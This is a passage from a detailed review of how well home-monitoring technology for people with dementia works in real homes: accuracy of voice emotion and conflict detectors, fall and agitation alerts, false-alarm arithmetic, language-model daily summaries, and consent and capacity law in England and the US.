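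| Detecting anger | Published result on IEMOCAP | 78.7% accuracy | F1 of 85.3% to 97.4% |
| Detecting conflict | 1,009 clips from 19 couples | F1 of 93.1% | F1 of 63.4% to 90.1% |

Testing in advance seems to have helped the team avoid weak models. When the team ran two rejected models on clips from the homes, both did much worse than the chosen ones. An emotion model with a published accuracy of 43.0% reached F1 scores of only 44.6% to 65.4%. The rejected speaker identification model reached 44.3% to 83.6% for caregivers' voices in the five homes with a result. The tests were a poorer guide to how well a promising model would do, since the conflict detector did well in testing but lost accuracy in every home.

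The anger detector's higher score in the homes doesn't show that it improved, because the two tests aren't comparable. The published figure is accuracy on one dataset, while the later figure is an F1 score on a specially selected set of clips.

### Why conflict detection got worse

The conflict detector did worst in the first three homes. The team asked the families what had happened, and each gave a different explanation.

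| Home | Conflict detector (F1) | Anger detector (F1) | What the team learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 88.8% | The family had moved the equipment to a hallway, far from where they usually talked |
| 2 | 65.9% | 87.2% | Builders were renovating the house |
| 3 | 70.7% | 91.8% | The caregiver's voice was almost inaudible |
| 4 | 86.2% | 92.9% | No problem reported |
| 5 | 82.7% | 85.3% | No problem reported |
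| 6 | 90.1% | 97.4% | No problem reported |

The team had not tested any of these situations before deployment. Its 11 types of household noise included cutlery and running taps but not power tools, and nobody in the test recordings whispered or spoke from another room. A developer can add construction noise to the next test, but the next home may have other sounds that the test doesn't include, such as a barking dog or an oxygen machine.

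The explanations are plausible but incomplete. The team did not check them, for instance by moving the microphone back and measuring again. Distance, noise and a faint voice should also have affected the anger detector, which still reached 87% to 92% in the same three homes. The conflict detector also scored 3 to 10 points below its test score in homes 4 to 6.

One possible reason for the difference is that a distant microphone may pick up one person in an argument much better than the other. Gao and colleagues mention earlier research in which overlapping speech was an important sign of conflict. The training data may be another reason. The team labelled the couples' clips by what the couples said, but the model received only prosody. It may have learned how those 19 couples sounded when they quarrelled, and a caregiver may sound quite different when arguing with a parent who has dementia.

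### What the home tests left out

The high scores for anger depend on how the team chose the clips. They took clips the system had flagged as angry and a roughly equal number picked at random from those it had not flagged. Anger is probably rare in most homes, so a purely random sample might contain hardly any. This method gives the labellers enough angry clips to work with, but it leaves out most of the anger the system missed.

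In an invented example, the detector flags 100 clips in one home, and 90 of them are angry. The labellers also check 100 clips that the detector did not flag and find one angry clip. On these 200 clips, the detector catches 90 of 91 angry ones, a sensitivity of 99%, and its F1 score is 94%. But if the home produced 9,900 unflagged clips and 1% of them were angry, the detector missed 99 angry clips. Its sensitivity for the whole home would then be 90 ÷ 189, or 48%, and its F1 score would be 62%.

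The team could have corrected for this by scaling up the number of missed clips to match all the unflagged speech. But a few hundred clips would still give only a rough estimate, because a single angry clip more or less would change the result a lot. The method is more reliable for precision, provided the labellers checked all the flagged clips or a random selection of them.

Speaker identification has a similar gap. The labellers checked only clips that the software had already accepted as the caregiver or the person with dementia. They could tell when it confused the two or accepted a stranger, but not when it discarded a resident's speech. A model that discarded half of what the caregiver said could still get an excellent score. The team also used only 28 clips from each of the first three homes, so a single mistake could change the result by several points.

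The tests of the emotion and conflict detectors did not account for television, and Gao and colleagues say they plan to develop versions that do. The clips from the homes may have included some television sound, but the caregivers whom Ko and colleagues interviewed had understood that they should keep the equipment away from televisions and radios. The scores may not apply to a small flat where the television is always on and there is no room to place a microphone away from it.

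The team also scored each step separately, but the system can react only to clips that pass all of them. If the first step passes 95% of the caregiver's angry clips, speaker identification passes 90% of those, and the emotion detector flags 90% of the clips that reach it, the whole system catches 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, of the angry clips. A family needs this figure for the whole system, and the paper does not provide one.

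The conflict scores have another problem. Gao and colleagues call the result an F1 score, but the calculation they describe is accuracy, because it counts a clip as a hit whenever the model and the labellers agreed, whether or not there was a conflict. If the two tests used different measures, that could explain part of the fall from 93.1%.

### Who decides whether someone was angry?

A detector's score is only as reliable as the ground truth, the record of what really happened. Researchers working with the Minder homes could confirm most of their night-time alerts because a person has either left the house or not, but it is much harder to establish whether someone was angry.

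The UVA team first planned to check its system against the caregivers' own answers to questions on their phones. Those answers often conflicted with the detectors' results, so the team hired five labellers to listen to the saved clips. This required keeping the recordings, which reduces privacy. The labellers sometimes disagreed with the caregivers' reports. Gao and colleagues took this as a sign that the caregivers had misjudged their own emotions, and they recommend outside labellers over self-reports.

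This position is reasonable for a system meant to point out anger that people have not noticed, because such a system has to be able to contradict its user. But if developers can always attribute disagreement to the caregiver's poor self-knowledge, no complaint from a caregiver can count as evidence that the system is wrong. The labellers' judgments need other support, such as evidence that the five agree with one another, and Gao and colleagues report no measure of agreement.

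Agreement between listeners is often weak, even after training. Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *DementiaBank-Emotion*, had raters label the emotion in 1,492 short stretches of speech. Half of the 108 speakers had Alzheimer's disease, and all of them were describing the same picture. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree:

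kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. If most clips sound neutral, so that raters would agree on 80% of them by chance, and they actually agree on 86%, kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 0.30. For the first batch of patients' speech, the raters' kappa was 0.09. The researchers then held a workshop to discuss difficult cases, and kappa rose to 0.31 for the second batch, then fell to 0.23 for the third. IEMOCAP, the dataset on which the UVA team based its choice of emotion model, has a similar kappa of 0.27, so a model that scores 78.7% on it is matching labels that individual raters often disagreed on.

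The experienced raters in this study said they listened for changes from each speaker's usual manner, which a stranger who hears five seconds of speech cannot do. The UVA study collected a month of baseline recordings in each home, and labellers could listen to some of these first to learn how a person normally sounds.

The caregivers Ko and colleagues interviewed estimated the system's accuracy at 20% to 90%. Among those who rated it low, one man said his reaction to having to repeat himself three or four times was "not really anger, it's just frustration." Others said the system reacted to stress unrelated to caregiving or missed stress they had not put into words.

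Caregivers may also have been judging the messages instead of the detector. According to Ko and colleagues, the system sent tips when it detected a stressful moment and also when the two people were likely to interact. A caregiver who received a breathing exercise during a quiet lunch would reasonably have counted it as a mistake, even though the detector had not triggered it.

The system can therefore be correct by one standard and wrong by another. The labellers judged whether a clip sounded angry, and the system did well by that standard on the clips they checked. The caregivers judged whether they had been angry, or whether the message had come at a sensible time. The man who was frustrated might still have benefited from a short break, in which case the wrong label did little harm. But he might equally have felt that a machine had accused him of losing his temper. Developers who give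 a single accuracy figure for emotion should explain whether it measures how clips sounded, how caregivers felt, or whether messages were well timed.

### Older voices, accents and speech affected by dementia

Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, cite a review that found people aged 65 or over in only 5 of 92 emotional speech datasets. They also ran an experiment with 12 Danish teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82. Each person said "It is time to get ready" in a happy, sad, angry and calm voice, in both Danish and English, and the researchers measured how far an emotion model's reading was from the intended emotion.

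There was no significant difference between the age groups or the languages. This is mildly encouraging, but with 12 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only gaps larger than one standard deviation. The participants were also acting on request, and people who are trying to sound angry may be easier to classify than people who are trying not to.

Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026) studied less artificial behaviour in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*. They recorded 52 young French adults doing computerised memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant, and compared them with older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment, from an earlier study with the same design. Models trained on video, sound and transcripts from the older group to predict emotion labels such as "frustrated" or "annoyed" performed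 at chance on the younger group. Results were inconclusive for models trained on the younger group and tested on the older one. This second test matters more for dementia care, because most emotion models learn from younger speakers.

The same study also found that models trained on older adults predicted older adults' emotions better than the equivalent models did for young adults, so the main obstacle may be a shortage of training data from older people. Among the young adults, words were more informative than sound, with average scores of 0.25 for text and 0.18 for audio on a scale where 1 is perfect. The UVA system's emotion and conflict detectors use only prosody, so they cannot use the words.

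Dementia itself may also change how emotion sounds. Jeong and colleagues' raters could not settle on a label for 137 of the 752 stretches of speech from people with Alzheimer's disease (18%), compared with 9 of 740 (1%) from healthy people. The ambiguous speech from patients was quieter, shorter and flatter in pitch. Differences in labelling may explain part of the gap, because the healthy group had fewer raters and they had no workshop. Healthy speakers also lowered their pitch noticeably when they sounded sad, while speakers with Alzheimer's disease barely changed theirs, but this comparison uses only 5 clips from one group and 15 from the other.

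When a system monitors both people, accuracy for the caregiver does not guarantee accuracy for the person with dementia. In the UVA homes, speaker identification worked about equally well for both. But Gao and colleagues do not give separate anger-detection scores for the two, and six homes are too few to compare speakers by accent or ethnicity.

In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 70 speech features, such as pause length, in four datasets in English and Mandarin. For 59 of them, the difference between healthy and impaired speakers changed direction between datasets. For example, people at risk paused more in some recordings and less in others. If a feature had no real connection with impairment, its direction in each dataset would be random, and all four would match only one time in eight. About 61 of 70 such features would then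 change direction between datasets, so 59 is close to what chance alone would produce. A minority of the features studied were consistent, including the share of pronouns, which was higher among impaired speakers in all four datasets.

Lu and colleagues also trained a model on the text of three datasets at a time and tested it on the fourth. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen impaired person a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC averaged 0.77 but ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.97. A family's home is like another unfamiliar dataset, so the family can't tell from the average where in that range to expect the model to perform.

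Systems that rely on transcripts are also vulnerable to speech recognition errors. *Affordable Audio Hardware and Artificial Intelligence Can Transform the Dementia Care Pipeline* (2025) describes microphones in the home of a Greek couple aged 87 and 90, both with dementia. The speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 transcribed their conversations poorly, which the researchers attribute to aged voices, dentures, long hesitations, unfinished sentences, television, echo and regional Greek speech. They tested one model in one home, and newer models may do better. The system passes the transcripts to a large language model, which writes a daily report on matters such as confusion and delusions, so transcription errors could easily look like signs of confusion.

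### Agitation, activity and falls

Motion sensors avoid the problems of voices and accents, but the gap between testing and use remains. In *Benchmarking Early Agitation Prediction in Community-Dwelling People with Dementia*, Abedi, Chu and Khan (2025) used 2,803 days of data from the homes of 56 people to predict whether each would become agitated in the next six hours. The records contained 135 episodes of agitation, 33 of them from one person.

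In one test, the researchers divided the data into five parts and tested their models on each part in turn after training on the other four, so the same person could appear in both training and testing. In the other, they left one person out of training and tested on that person, which is closer to using the system in a new home. A version of gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did nearly as well in the second test, with sensitivity falling from 81.5% to 78.5% and specificity staying at about 91%. Another model's sensitivity was only 13% in the first test and fell to 5% in the second.

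Even the better model had an F1 score of 18.3% for people who weren't in its training data, because agitation was so rare that false predictions far outnumbered correct ones. In one version, gradient boosting never predicted agitation but still classified 98.75% of the periods correctly.

Abedi and colleagues' best result, an AUC of 0.97, came from an easier test in which the same people appeared in both the training and test data. It also required information about whether the person was agitated at that moment, which someone would have to enter in an ordinary home. About 70% of the sleep data were missing, so the researchers excluded sleep. The records also contain no agitation between midnight and six in the morning. The participants may all have been calm then, but caregivers are also most likely to be asleep during those hours and unable to report anything.

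*Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring* (Lee, Weakley and colleagues, 2026) describes moving a system from a laboratory flat into two homes. Its plug-in sensors pick up vibrations from activities such as walking, turning on a shower or handling a medicine bottle. In the flat, four healthy young adults performed a set list of activities while cameras recorded them. The signals from four kinds of activity formed distinct groups, a promising sign. The researchers then installed the sensors in the home of an 84-year-old woman with dementia, with sticky notes asking her not to unplug them. She unplugged all of them within the week and later did not remember doing so.

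In the second home, where an 88-year-old woman with dementia lived, the researchers compared sensor positions chosen by her son with positions recommended by a large language model. All of the son's sensors stayed in place, but they produced the weakest signal. The sensors in the recommended positions gave a better signal, but one of them, in plain sight on a counter, showed signs of tampering. The position with the best signal may therefore be one where the person with dementia will disturb the sensor.

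Lee and colleagues do not report how accurately the system recognised activities in either home. They had no labelled data from the first home and only 30 minutes of video from the second. They describe ground truth in homes as "difficult if not impossible" to obtain. An observer walking around to take notes would also set off the vibration sensors.

A log of button presses does not reliably show what a person with dementia can do. *Remindful* (Lai and Mihailidis, 2026) tested a tablet-based reminder system with two families. The log showed responses to 120 of 144 reminders in one home, but only 252 of 979 in the other. The low response rate in the second home did not necessarily mean serious decline, because the man sometimes did the task after the reminder had expired, and the couple were often out. In the first home, other members of the household noticed reminders and acted on them, so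 a completed task did not prove that the person with dementia had done it alone. A detector trained on such logs would learn the family's timetable as much as the person's abilities.

Falls may be the hardest events to test, because developers can't ask frail people to fall and often use falls staged by healthy volunteers on mats instead. Kadem and colleagues describe a laser-based sensor that detected falls with high precision, but its designers made it for institutions, where rooms and routines are more uniform. The sound classifier in the Greek home learned its categories from YouTube clips, and the researchers treat labels such as "thump" and "crash" as signs of a possible fall. A dropped saucepan can get the same label, and a person who slides slowly from a chair to the carpet may make no sound that the classifier recognises.

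## How many alerts will be false, and what happens after one?

Even a detector that stays accurate in a real home can send mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the moments the detector checks. Events are usually far more frequent in test sets than in a home, so precision can be much higher in testing than in the family's home.

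### The arithmetic of rare events

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose two people talk for four hours a day, and the software cuts the sound into 5-second clips, as the UVA voice system does. That makes 2,880 clips a day. Suppose also that 1% of the clips contain conflict, and that the detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

- Of the 29 clips with conflict, the detector catches 26 and misses 3.
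- Of the 2,851 clips without conflict, it wrongly flags 5%, or 143.
- Of the 169 clips it flags, only 26 contain conflict, so its precision is about 15%.

Now suppose the developers test the same detector on 2,880 clips, half of which contain conflict. It flags 1,296 clips correctly and 72 wrongly, and its precision is 95%. The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

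This detector's precision would be 67% at a base rate of 10%, but under 2% at a base rate of 0.1%. Catching every real conflict (100% sensitivity) would raise precision in the four-hour example only from 15% to 17%. Specificity would have to rise from 95% to 99.1% for half the flagged clips to be correct.

The UVA anger detector seems to have done much better than this. The lowest F1 score that Gao and colleagues reported for anger in any home was 85.3%, so at least 74% of the flagged clips must have sounded angry to the labellers. The detector also flagged few clips. The first home's sample had 233 clips, about half of them flagged. If the labellers heard every flagged clip, the detector flagged about 117 in four months, or roughly one a day. These figures don't cover conflict or most of the anger that the detector missed.

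### Trading false alarms for missed events

Most detectors produce a score and send an alert when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more real events.

Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, measured this trade-off with a motion sensor on the lower back, using recordings of 143 real falls and 180 hours of ordinary daytime activity. The participants had a moderate to high risk of falling, some because of conditions such as Parkinson's disease, but the study did not focus on dementia. The last column converts the hourly rate into a 12-hour day.

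| Falls caught | False alarms per hour | False alarms per 12-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| 64% | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 81% | 0.56 | 7 |
| 94% | 2.78 | 33 |
| 95% | 5.56 | 67 |

At the middle setting, 54% of the detector's alarms were real falls, but only because the data included 143 falls in a short period. For someone who falls once a month and wears the sensor for 12 hours a day, the middle setting would produce about 200 false alarms a month, or 250 for every fall it caught. The strictest setting would produce about 40 for every fall it caught and miss nearly half the falls. A family willing to make 20 needless checks to catch one fall would find both settings unacceptable.

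Palmerini and colleagues considered one false alarm every two hours too many for practical use. They recommend that researchers always report false alarms per hour, because percentages can mislead. One of their weaker models had a specificity of 95.5% and still produced more than five false alarms an hour.

Developers can also group clips, so that one mistaken clip is not enough to trigger an alert. In the illustrative home, four hours of speech make 240 one-minute blocks of 12 clips each. The next table shows what happens if the system sends an alert only when it flags a minimum number of clips in a block, assuming that mistakes occur independently.

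| Flagged clips needed in a minute | False alerts per day | Chance of catching a full minute of conflict | Chance of catching a 15-second outburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 5 | Over 99% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.5 | Over 99% | 29% |

Grouping works well for long arguments but misses short outbursts. It also delays the alert, which matters little if the alert prompts a breathing exercise but more if someone is leaving the house.

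Assuming that mistakes are independent is optimistic, because whatever causes one mistake often causes the next. If a television drama made the detector flag 30% of calm clips for an hour, the strictest rule in the table would still produce about 30 false alerts in that hour. Developers therefore have to use continuous recordings from homes to measure the benefit of grouping.

*Affordable Audio Hardware and Artificial Intelligence Can Transform the Dementia Care Pipeline* describes the microphone system in the Greek home, which uses a grouping rule of this kind. The software divides each recording into overlapping 2-second windows and labels the whole recording "agitated" if at least 20% of the windows are. The low cut-off is meant to catch brief shouts. The developer tested the rule on 22 agitated and 22 neutral recordings, but the couple was rarely agitated and had produced thousands of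 neutral recordings. Performance on the balanced set is therefore a poor guide to how many of the daily "agitated" labels would be correct.

### False and missed alerts in use

Field tests of fall detectors have usually been small. In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, nine care home residents wore sensors for a total of 214 hours. The detector caught the only fall and gave 10 false alarms, or about one every 21 hours. Five young adults who wore the same kind of sensors for almost 29 hours had no false alarms, so a trial on healthy volunteers would have underestimated the false-alarm rate among residents.

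The false alarm rate can also differ greatly between people. *Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* describes a test in which three people carried a phone in their pocket at home for two to seven days. With the detector set to catch 90% of falls, they had 1.0, 4.6 and 1.1 false alarms a day. With a simpler method, two of them had fewer than five a day and the third had 357.

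Fall detectors can also miss falls. Palmerini and colleagues cite a test in which a wearable device caught only 25% of real falls, although its manufacturer had reported a sensitivity of 94% based on simulated falls. In a nursing home, a pendant caught 19% of the falls that staff recorded. Caregivers interviewed for *Exploring the Needs and Requirements of Informal Caregivers of Older Adults* said their relatives often took fall alarms off at night, when a trip to the toilet can be dangerous.

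Alerts for night-time departures have been more reliable. The researchers who wrote the door and movement rules for the Minder homes confirmed 91% of the alerts, probably because few other events produce the same sequence of signals. Agitation is much harder to predict. The better of Abedi and colleagues' models had an F1 score of 18.3%, which implies a precision of about 10%, so about nine in ten of its warnings would have been wrong.

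Even when a reading is correct, somebody has to decide whether it matters. In *Remote Monitoring of Physiology in People Living With Dementia*, researchers applied the cut-offs of NEWS, a British hospital score for detecting deterioration, to measurements that people with dementia had taken at home. The lower cut-off would have triggered an alert for 9.46% of measurements, or one every four days for the median participant. The higher one would have triggered an alert for 3.03%, or one every 15 days. A team responsible for 100 such people would receive about 23 alerts a day with the lower cut-off and 7 with the higher one. These counts do not show how many people were ill, so they cannot show which cut-off is better.

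### What caregivers do about unwelcome alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts, or respond to them more slowly, after receiving too many. The studies of dementia caregivers include complaints that fit this pattern but do not establish how many false alarms a family will tolerate.

Zmora, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *Caregiver Responses to Remote Activity Monitor Alerts of Persons With Dementia*, followed 62 caregivers for six months. Of the caregivers' comments, 28% were positive, 34% neutral or mixed and 38% negative. Complaints included false alarms, accidental triggers and lost sleep. The number of alerts fell over the six months, perhaps because families adjusted their settings or some sensors stopped working. The number of alerts was not associated with changes in caregivers' distress or confidence, but the researchers counted correct and false alerts together, and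 the two may affect caregivers very differently.

An alert can be stressful before anyone knows whether it is correct. Caregivers and care professionals interviewed for *Requirements for Unobtrusive Monitoring to Support Home-Based Dementia Care* expected that not knowing whether to respond would cause stress instead of reassurance. They wanted an overall picture of the person's situation without having to check constantly for new information. One caregiver in *Exploring the Needs and Requirements of Informal Caregivers of Older Adults* listened to a relative's home through a smart speaker so sensitive that turning a page sounded like an earthquake, which "really frightened" the caregiver at first.

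Some caregivers who used the UVA system never saw a message because they had left the study phone in another room or were out at work or running errands. Others heard it, meant to respond soon and forgot. A developer who sees only an unanswered message cannot tell whether the caregiver rejected it, missed it or was busy providing care.

### Who receives the alert, and who can act?

An accurate alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In the Swedish TECH@HOME trial, Malmgren Fänge and colleagues planned for the system to text or call the caregiver and, if there was no answer, to try up to six other numbers in an order the caregiver had chosen. Its triggers ranged from an open front door to a refrigerator that nobody had opened for 24 hours. If the person has wandered off, someone has to look for them at once, whereas a neighbour could check on the refrigerator the next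 morning.

Responsibility can also vary between services that use similar sensors. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* describes three English councils under invented names. In Riverbourne, a monitoring team reviews the data and contacts the family about urgent alerts and worrying changes. In Eastvale, the technology company handles urgent alerts such as falls, while the family watches for gradual changes. Steelgate's sensors send no urgent alerts. Their long-term data go to the care provider and a council team, and after a hospital stay the family and the supplier share the monitoring. A family that moved from Riverbourne to Eastvale could wrongly assume that somebody else was still watching for a slow decline.

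Professional monitoring spares the caregiver some false alarms, but staff must handle them instead. Serban reports that the teams supporting the Minder homes face growing workloads from alerts, technical problems and phone calls, and struggle to prioritize without more information about what is happening in the home.

Caregivers' needs also depend on where they are. In the homes where Lai and Mihailidis tested their reminder system, a granddaughter liked being notified at work that her grandfather was "up and active". A brother who lived elsewhere wanted alerts so he could follow up. The wife who lived with the other participant was ill and taking medication herself. She found the reminders useful as prompts for herself but had no time to review reports.

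*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review of studies in hospitals and care homes, found that the evidence did not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries, even where staff are on duty. An alarm after a fall cannot prevent that fall, but it may shorten the time someone spends on the floor. It may not do even that if the caregiver is an hour away and no neighbour has a key.

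### Advice at the wrong moment

The UVA system sends alerts as advice. The researchers expected caregivers to do the suggested exercise within 30 to 60 minutes and then answer questions about it, so a mistaken message could take more of their time than a glance at the phone.

One man caring for a parent told Ko and colleagues that alerts "would always happen at the worst possible time", when he was in the middle of something. Better detection would not solve this, because a system that responds to conflict will often send its message while the caregiver is still dealing with it, perhaps while helping an upset person get dressed.

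The wording of the messages was easier to fix. Some caregivers in the first six homes complained that certain messages were insensitive and harsh, which discouraged them from trying the exercises. The app loaded its messages from a database, so the UVA team could reword them for everyone without rebuilding the app. Gao and colleagues report that the caregivers then no longer found the messages harsh. The team also added positive feedback for caregivers who had followed a suggestion, and sent it more often when caregivers asked for more.

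These changes did not satisfy everyone. In interviews, some of the ten caregivers who finished the study called the encouraging words superficial and the "time-out" advice childish. One woman, a former first-grade teacher, associated a time-out with sending a naughty child to the corner. Others thought they had to leave the room, although the advice meant only taking a break from the interaction. Some may have been remembering the earlier wording, but "time-out" is a poor term to use with adults who may already feel guilty.

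Caregivers suggested ways around the timing problem. One wanted to start a breathing exercise himself while his mother napped and have the app keep count. Another suggestion was to replace immediate messages with a graph of stress levels. Ko and colleagues propose software that recognises care tasks and holds messages until the task is over, but this would require another detector, which would make its own errors. A graph or an evening review is simpler. Neither can interrupt an argument, but both can still help caregivers notice their own stress, a benefit several of them described.

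In another study, Anderson and colleagues changed how certain the alerts sounded in a system that sent agitation warnings to caregivers' smartwatches. In the first home to receive them, the message asked "Is this agitation" and the caregiver answered yes or no. The next five homes got only the words "Upcoming Agitation". Most interviewed caregivers had no problem with the notifications, but one found them irritating because they came too late. Caregivers have to answer the question, but its wording makes clear that the system may be wrong, and their answers let the developers count its mistakes. The statement is quicker to read but misleading when the prediction is wrong.

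### Daily summaries written by a language model

Some newer systems use a large language model to turn a day of sensor data into a short report. This could reduce interruptions, since caregivers can read the report when convenient. It also creates a new kind of error, because a fluent report can present a doubtful guess as fact.

*An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) describes summaries for families who live far from older relatives. Software first turns each reading into a sentence, for example that a phone was connected to Wi-Fi between two times. A language model then combines the sentences into hourly summaries and, in later steps, a daily one. An early mistake can therefore reach the final report with nothing to mark it as doubtful. The summaries also include a category showing whether the person used the devices as intended, which helps a reader distinguish a quiet day from one when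 the watch wasn't charged.

A related system that answers questions about sensor data reached 87.93% accuracy and 66.19% consistency. If each of ten statements in a daily summary independently had an 88% chance of being right, the whole summary would be correct about 28% of the time.

In the Greek home, ChatGPT-5 received the week's sound labels and wrote a report on the previous day. Each sound had three possible labels with probabilities. In one example, the most likely label was "cough", at only 37%. A report with only "he coughed at 15:43" would leave out that uncertainty.

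The developer also asked the model to find delusions in 50 conversations. It flagged all five that contained delusions and none of the other 45. But he had transcribed the conversations by hand, so the test left out the speech recognition errors that would affect an automatic system. No false alarms in 45 conversations is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. In a home with 200 recorded conversations a day, that would be as many as 13 false reports of delusion daily.

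He asked the model for a clear, direct answer and wrote "Never give vague answers," which could make a wrong answer sound more certain. He also included a short history of the couple, stating that nobody else was in the home except the paid care workers and two visiting relatives. If a plumber came and the woman mentioned a strange man in the kitchen, the model could wrongly label her accurate remark a delusion. Newer models may reason better than ChatGPT-5, but somebody would still have to tell them about the plumber.

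The records can still be useful. Speech labels between midnight and seven in the morning showed that the couple often got up and talked after the care workers had left. A doctor adjusted their medication, and the pattern stopped. In this case, people looked at when sounds were recorded and did not rely on the model's interpretation.

A false fall alarm is usually easy to check by going into the room, but a false account of yesterday is harder to check, especially for a relative who lives elsewhere or a person with dementia who may not remember the day. Lai and Mihailidis gave caregivers weekly percentages of answered reminders, which could look more meaningful than they were. They suggest comparing longer periods and letting caregivers mark absences. A language model could make the same percentages more persuasive by adding an explanation.

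Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the model's input. In *X-BCD* (2026), statistical software first identifies changes in a household's routine, and the language model only describes those changes, with instructions to avoid unsupported medical conclusions. The researchers still consider invented statements a significant challenge and propose software that checks each report against the raw sensor values. Such a check could confirm that someone got out of bed four times, but not that the person was confused.

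## Who has to agree, and what if the person with dementia cannot?

A caregiver or another relative usually suggests monitoring, and the person whose life the alerts and reports describe may not be able to understand what it involves. Many people in the early stages of dementia can decide for themselves whether they want sensors at home, so a diagnosis alone doesn't show that someone is unable to consent. People who can no longer make the decision can still object.

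### Capacity, assent and dissent

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A woman with dementia may be able to decide about a switch on the front door, because she can see it and one sentence explains it, but not about a microphone whose software classifies her mood and stores the result elsewhere. She may also find either decision easier in the morning, so a relative who asks only in the evening may wrongly conclude that she can't choose.

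When someone lacks the capacity to make a decision, another person may have legal authority to consent for them, which is called proxy consent. Assent is agreement, in words or behaviour, from someone who may lack the capacity for legal consent, and dissent is refusal. Dissent is easy to miss. For example, a man who covers a sensor with a tea towel every morning may be objecting to it or tidying up.

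A person with dementia who dislikes a watch can take it off, but their objection to a wall-mounted motion sensor has no effect unless someone else notices and acts on it. In one study that Kadem and colleagues review, 17 nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia wore motion sensors on their wrists and ankles for four weeks, and noncompliance affected 11% of the recordings. Some of that noncompliance may have been refusal.

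### The legal test in England and Wales

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it
- communicate a decision, by any means

The law presumes that everyone has capacity, and anyone who thinks a person lacks it has to show that this is more likely than not. Before reaching that conclusion, they must take all practicable steps to help the person decide, such as using simple language or pictures. Making an unwise choice doesn't prove that someone lacks capacity.

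Löbe and Petersen (2025) give an example of such help in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*. They interviewed 12 people with dementia in Germany, ten of them at an early stage, and used simple wording and comic strips to explain a GPS bracelet, a camera system that recognises emotions and a dressing aid. The interviewees and 15 family caregivers saw possible gains in safety and independence, but worried about privacy and about technology that patronises its users. The interviews suggest that families can have this conversation while the dementia is still mild, although discussing an imaginary device is easier than deciding about one's own bedroom.

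Under the Act, someone who can remember the information for only a short time may still be able to decide. So a man who understands a door sensor, agrees to it and forgets about it two hours later may have made a valid decision. But the monitoring continues after he forgets, so he has no real chance to change his mind unless somebody keeps reminding him that the sensor is there.

If he lacks capacity, whoever decides for him must act in his best interests. They must consider his past and present wishes, particularly anything he wrote down while he had capacity, and whether something less restrictive would work just as well. They must also involve him as far as they can and, where practicable, consult the people who care for him. A caregiver who takes reasonable steps to check his capacity, and reasonably believes that an act of care is in his best interests, has the same protection from liability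 as if he had consented. The Act doesn't mention home monitoring, but installing a fall sensor could plausibly count as an act of care.

Marriage alone doesn't give anyone the power to consent for a spouse. A lasting power of attorney for personal welfare does give someone authority to decide for another person, but that person has to sign it while they still have capacity, and it has to be registered. The attorney can make welfare decisions only when the person can't. A power of attorney that covers only property and money doesn't extend to welfare decisions.

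Research has stricter rules. According to the Health Research Authority's *Mental Capacity Act* guidance, nobody can consent to research for an adult who lacks capacity, except in drug trials, which come under separate regulations. The researcher asks a "consultee", usually an unpaid caregiver or relative, what the person would have wanted. If the consultee advises against taking part, the researcher must leave the person out. A recognised ethics committee must also approve the study. Earlier consent generally lapses when the person loses capacity, so a team that wants to keep monitoring needs the committee's approval and a consultee's advice.

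Researchers must also stop doing anything to which the participant appears to object, unless it protects them from harm or relieves pain. If the participant indicates a wish to leave, the team must withdraw them without delay, unless stopping a treatment would seriously endanger their health. A family therefore has more room to override an objection than a research team installing the same sensor. This is partly because research also serves other people's interests.

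### Proxy rules in the United States

The United States has no single equivalent. For federally funded research, regulations known as the Common Rule let a "legally authorized representative" consent for someone who can't. State law determines who that is, and where a state has no relevant law, the institution's policy applies. The regulations require additional safeguards for people with impaired decision-making, but they don't set out an assent procedure for adults.

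State law can be more specific. California's Health and Safety Code ranks who may consent to certain medical research on another person's behalf, starting with an agent that person appointed in an advance directive. No one on the list may consent if the person dissents or resists.

These rules don't help much when a family simply buys a system. State laws often let a spouse or adult child agree to medical treatment, but a consumer camera may not count as treatment. What a power of attorney covers depends on its wording. In practice, a relative can accept the company's terms and switch the system on without anyone checking whether the person with dementia agreed.

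### How two research teams asked

The UVA voice system picks up the voices of both the caregiver and the person with dementia, so its developers required signed consent from both. *Recruitment Challenges and Strategies in a Technology-Based Intervention for Dementia Caregivers* (Ko, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the caregiver gave proxy consent if the person with dementia couldn't consent. It doesn't report how the team judged who could consent, how many caregivers signed as proxies, or whether anyone asked for consent again during the four months.

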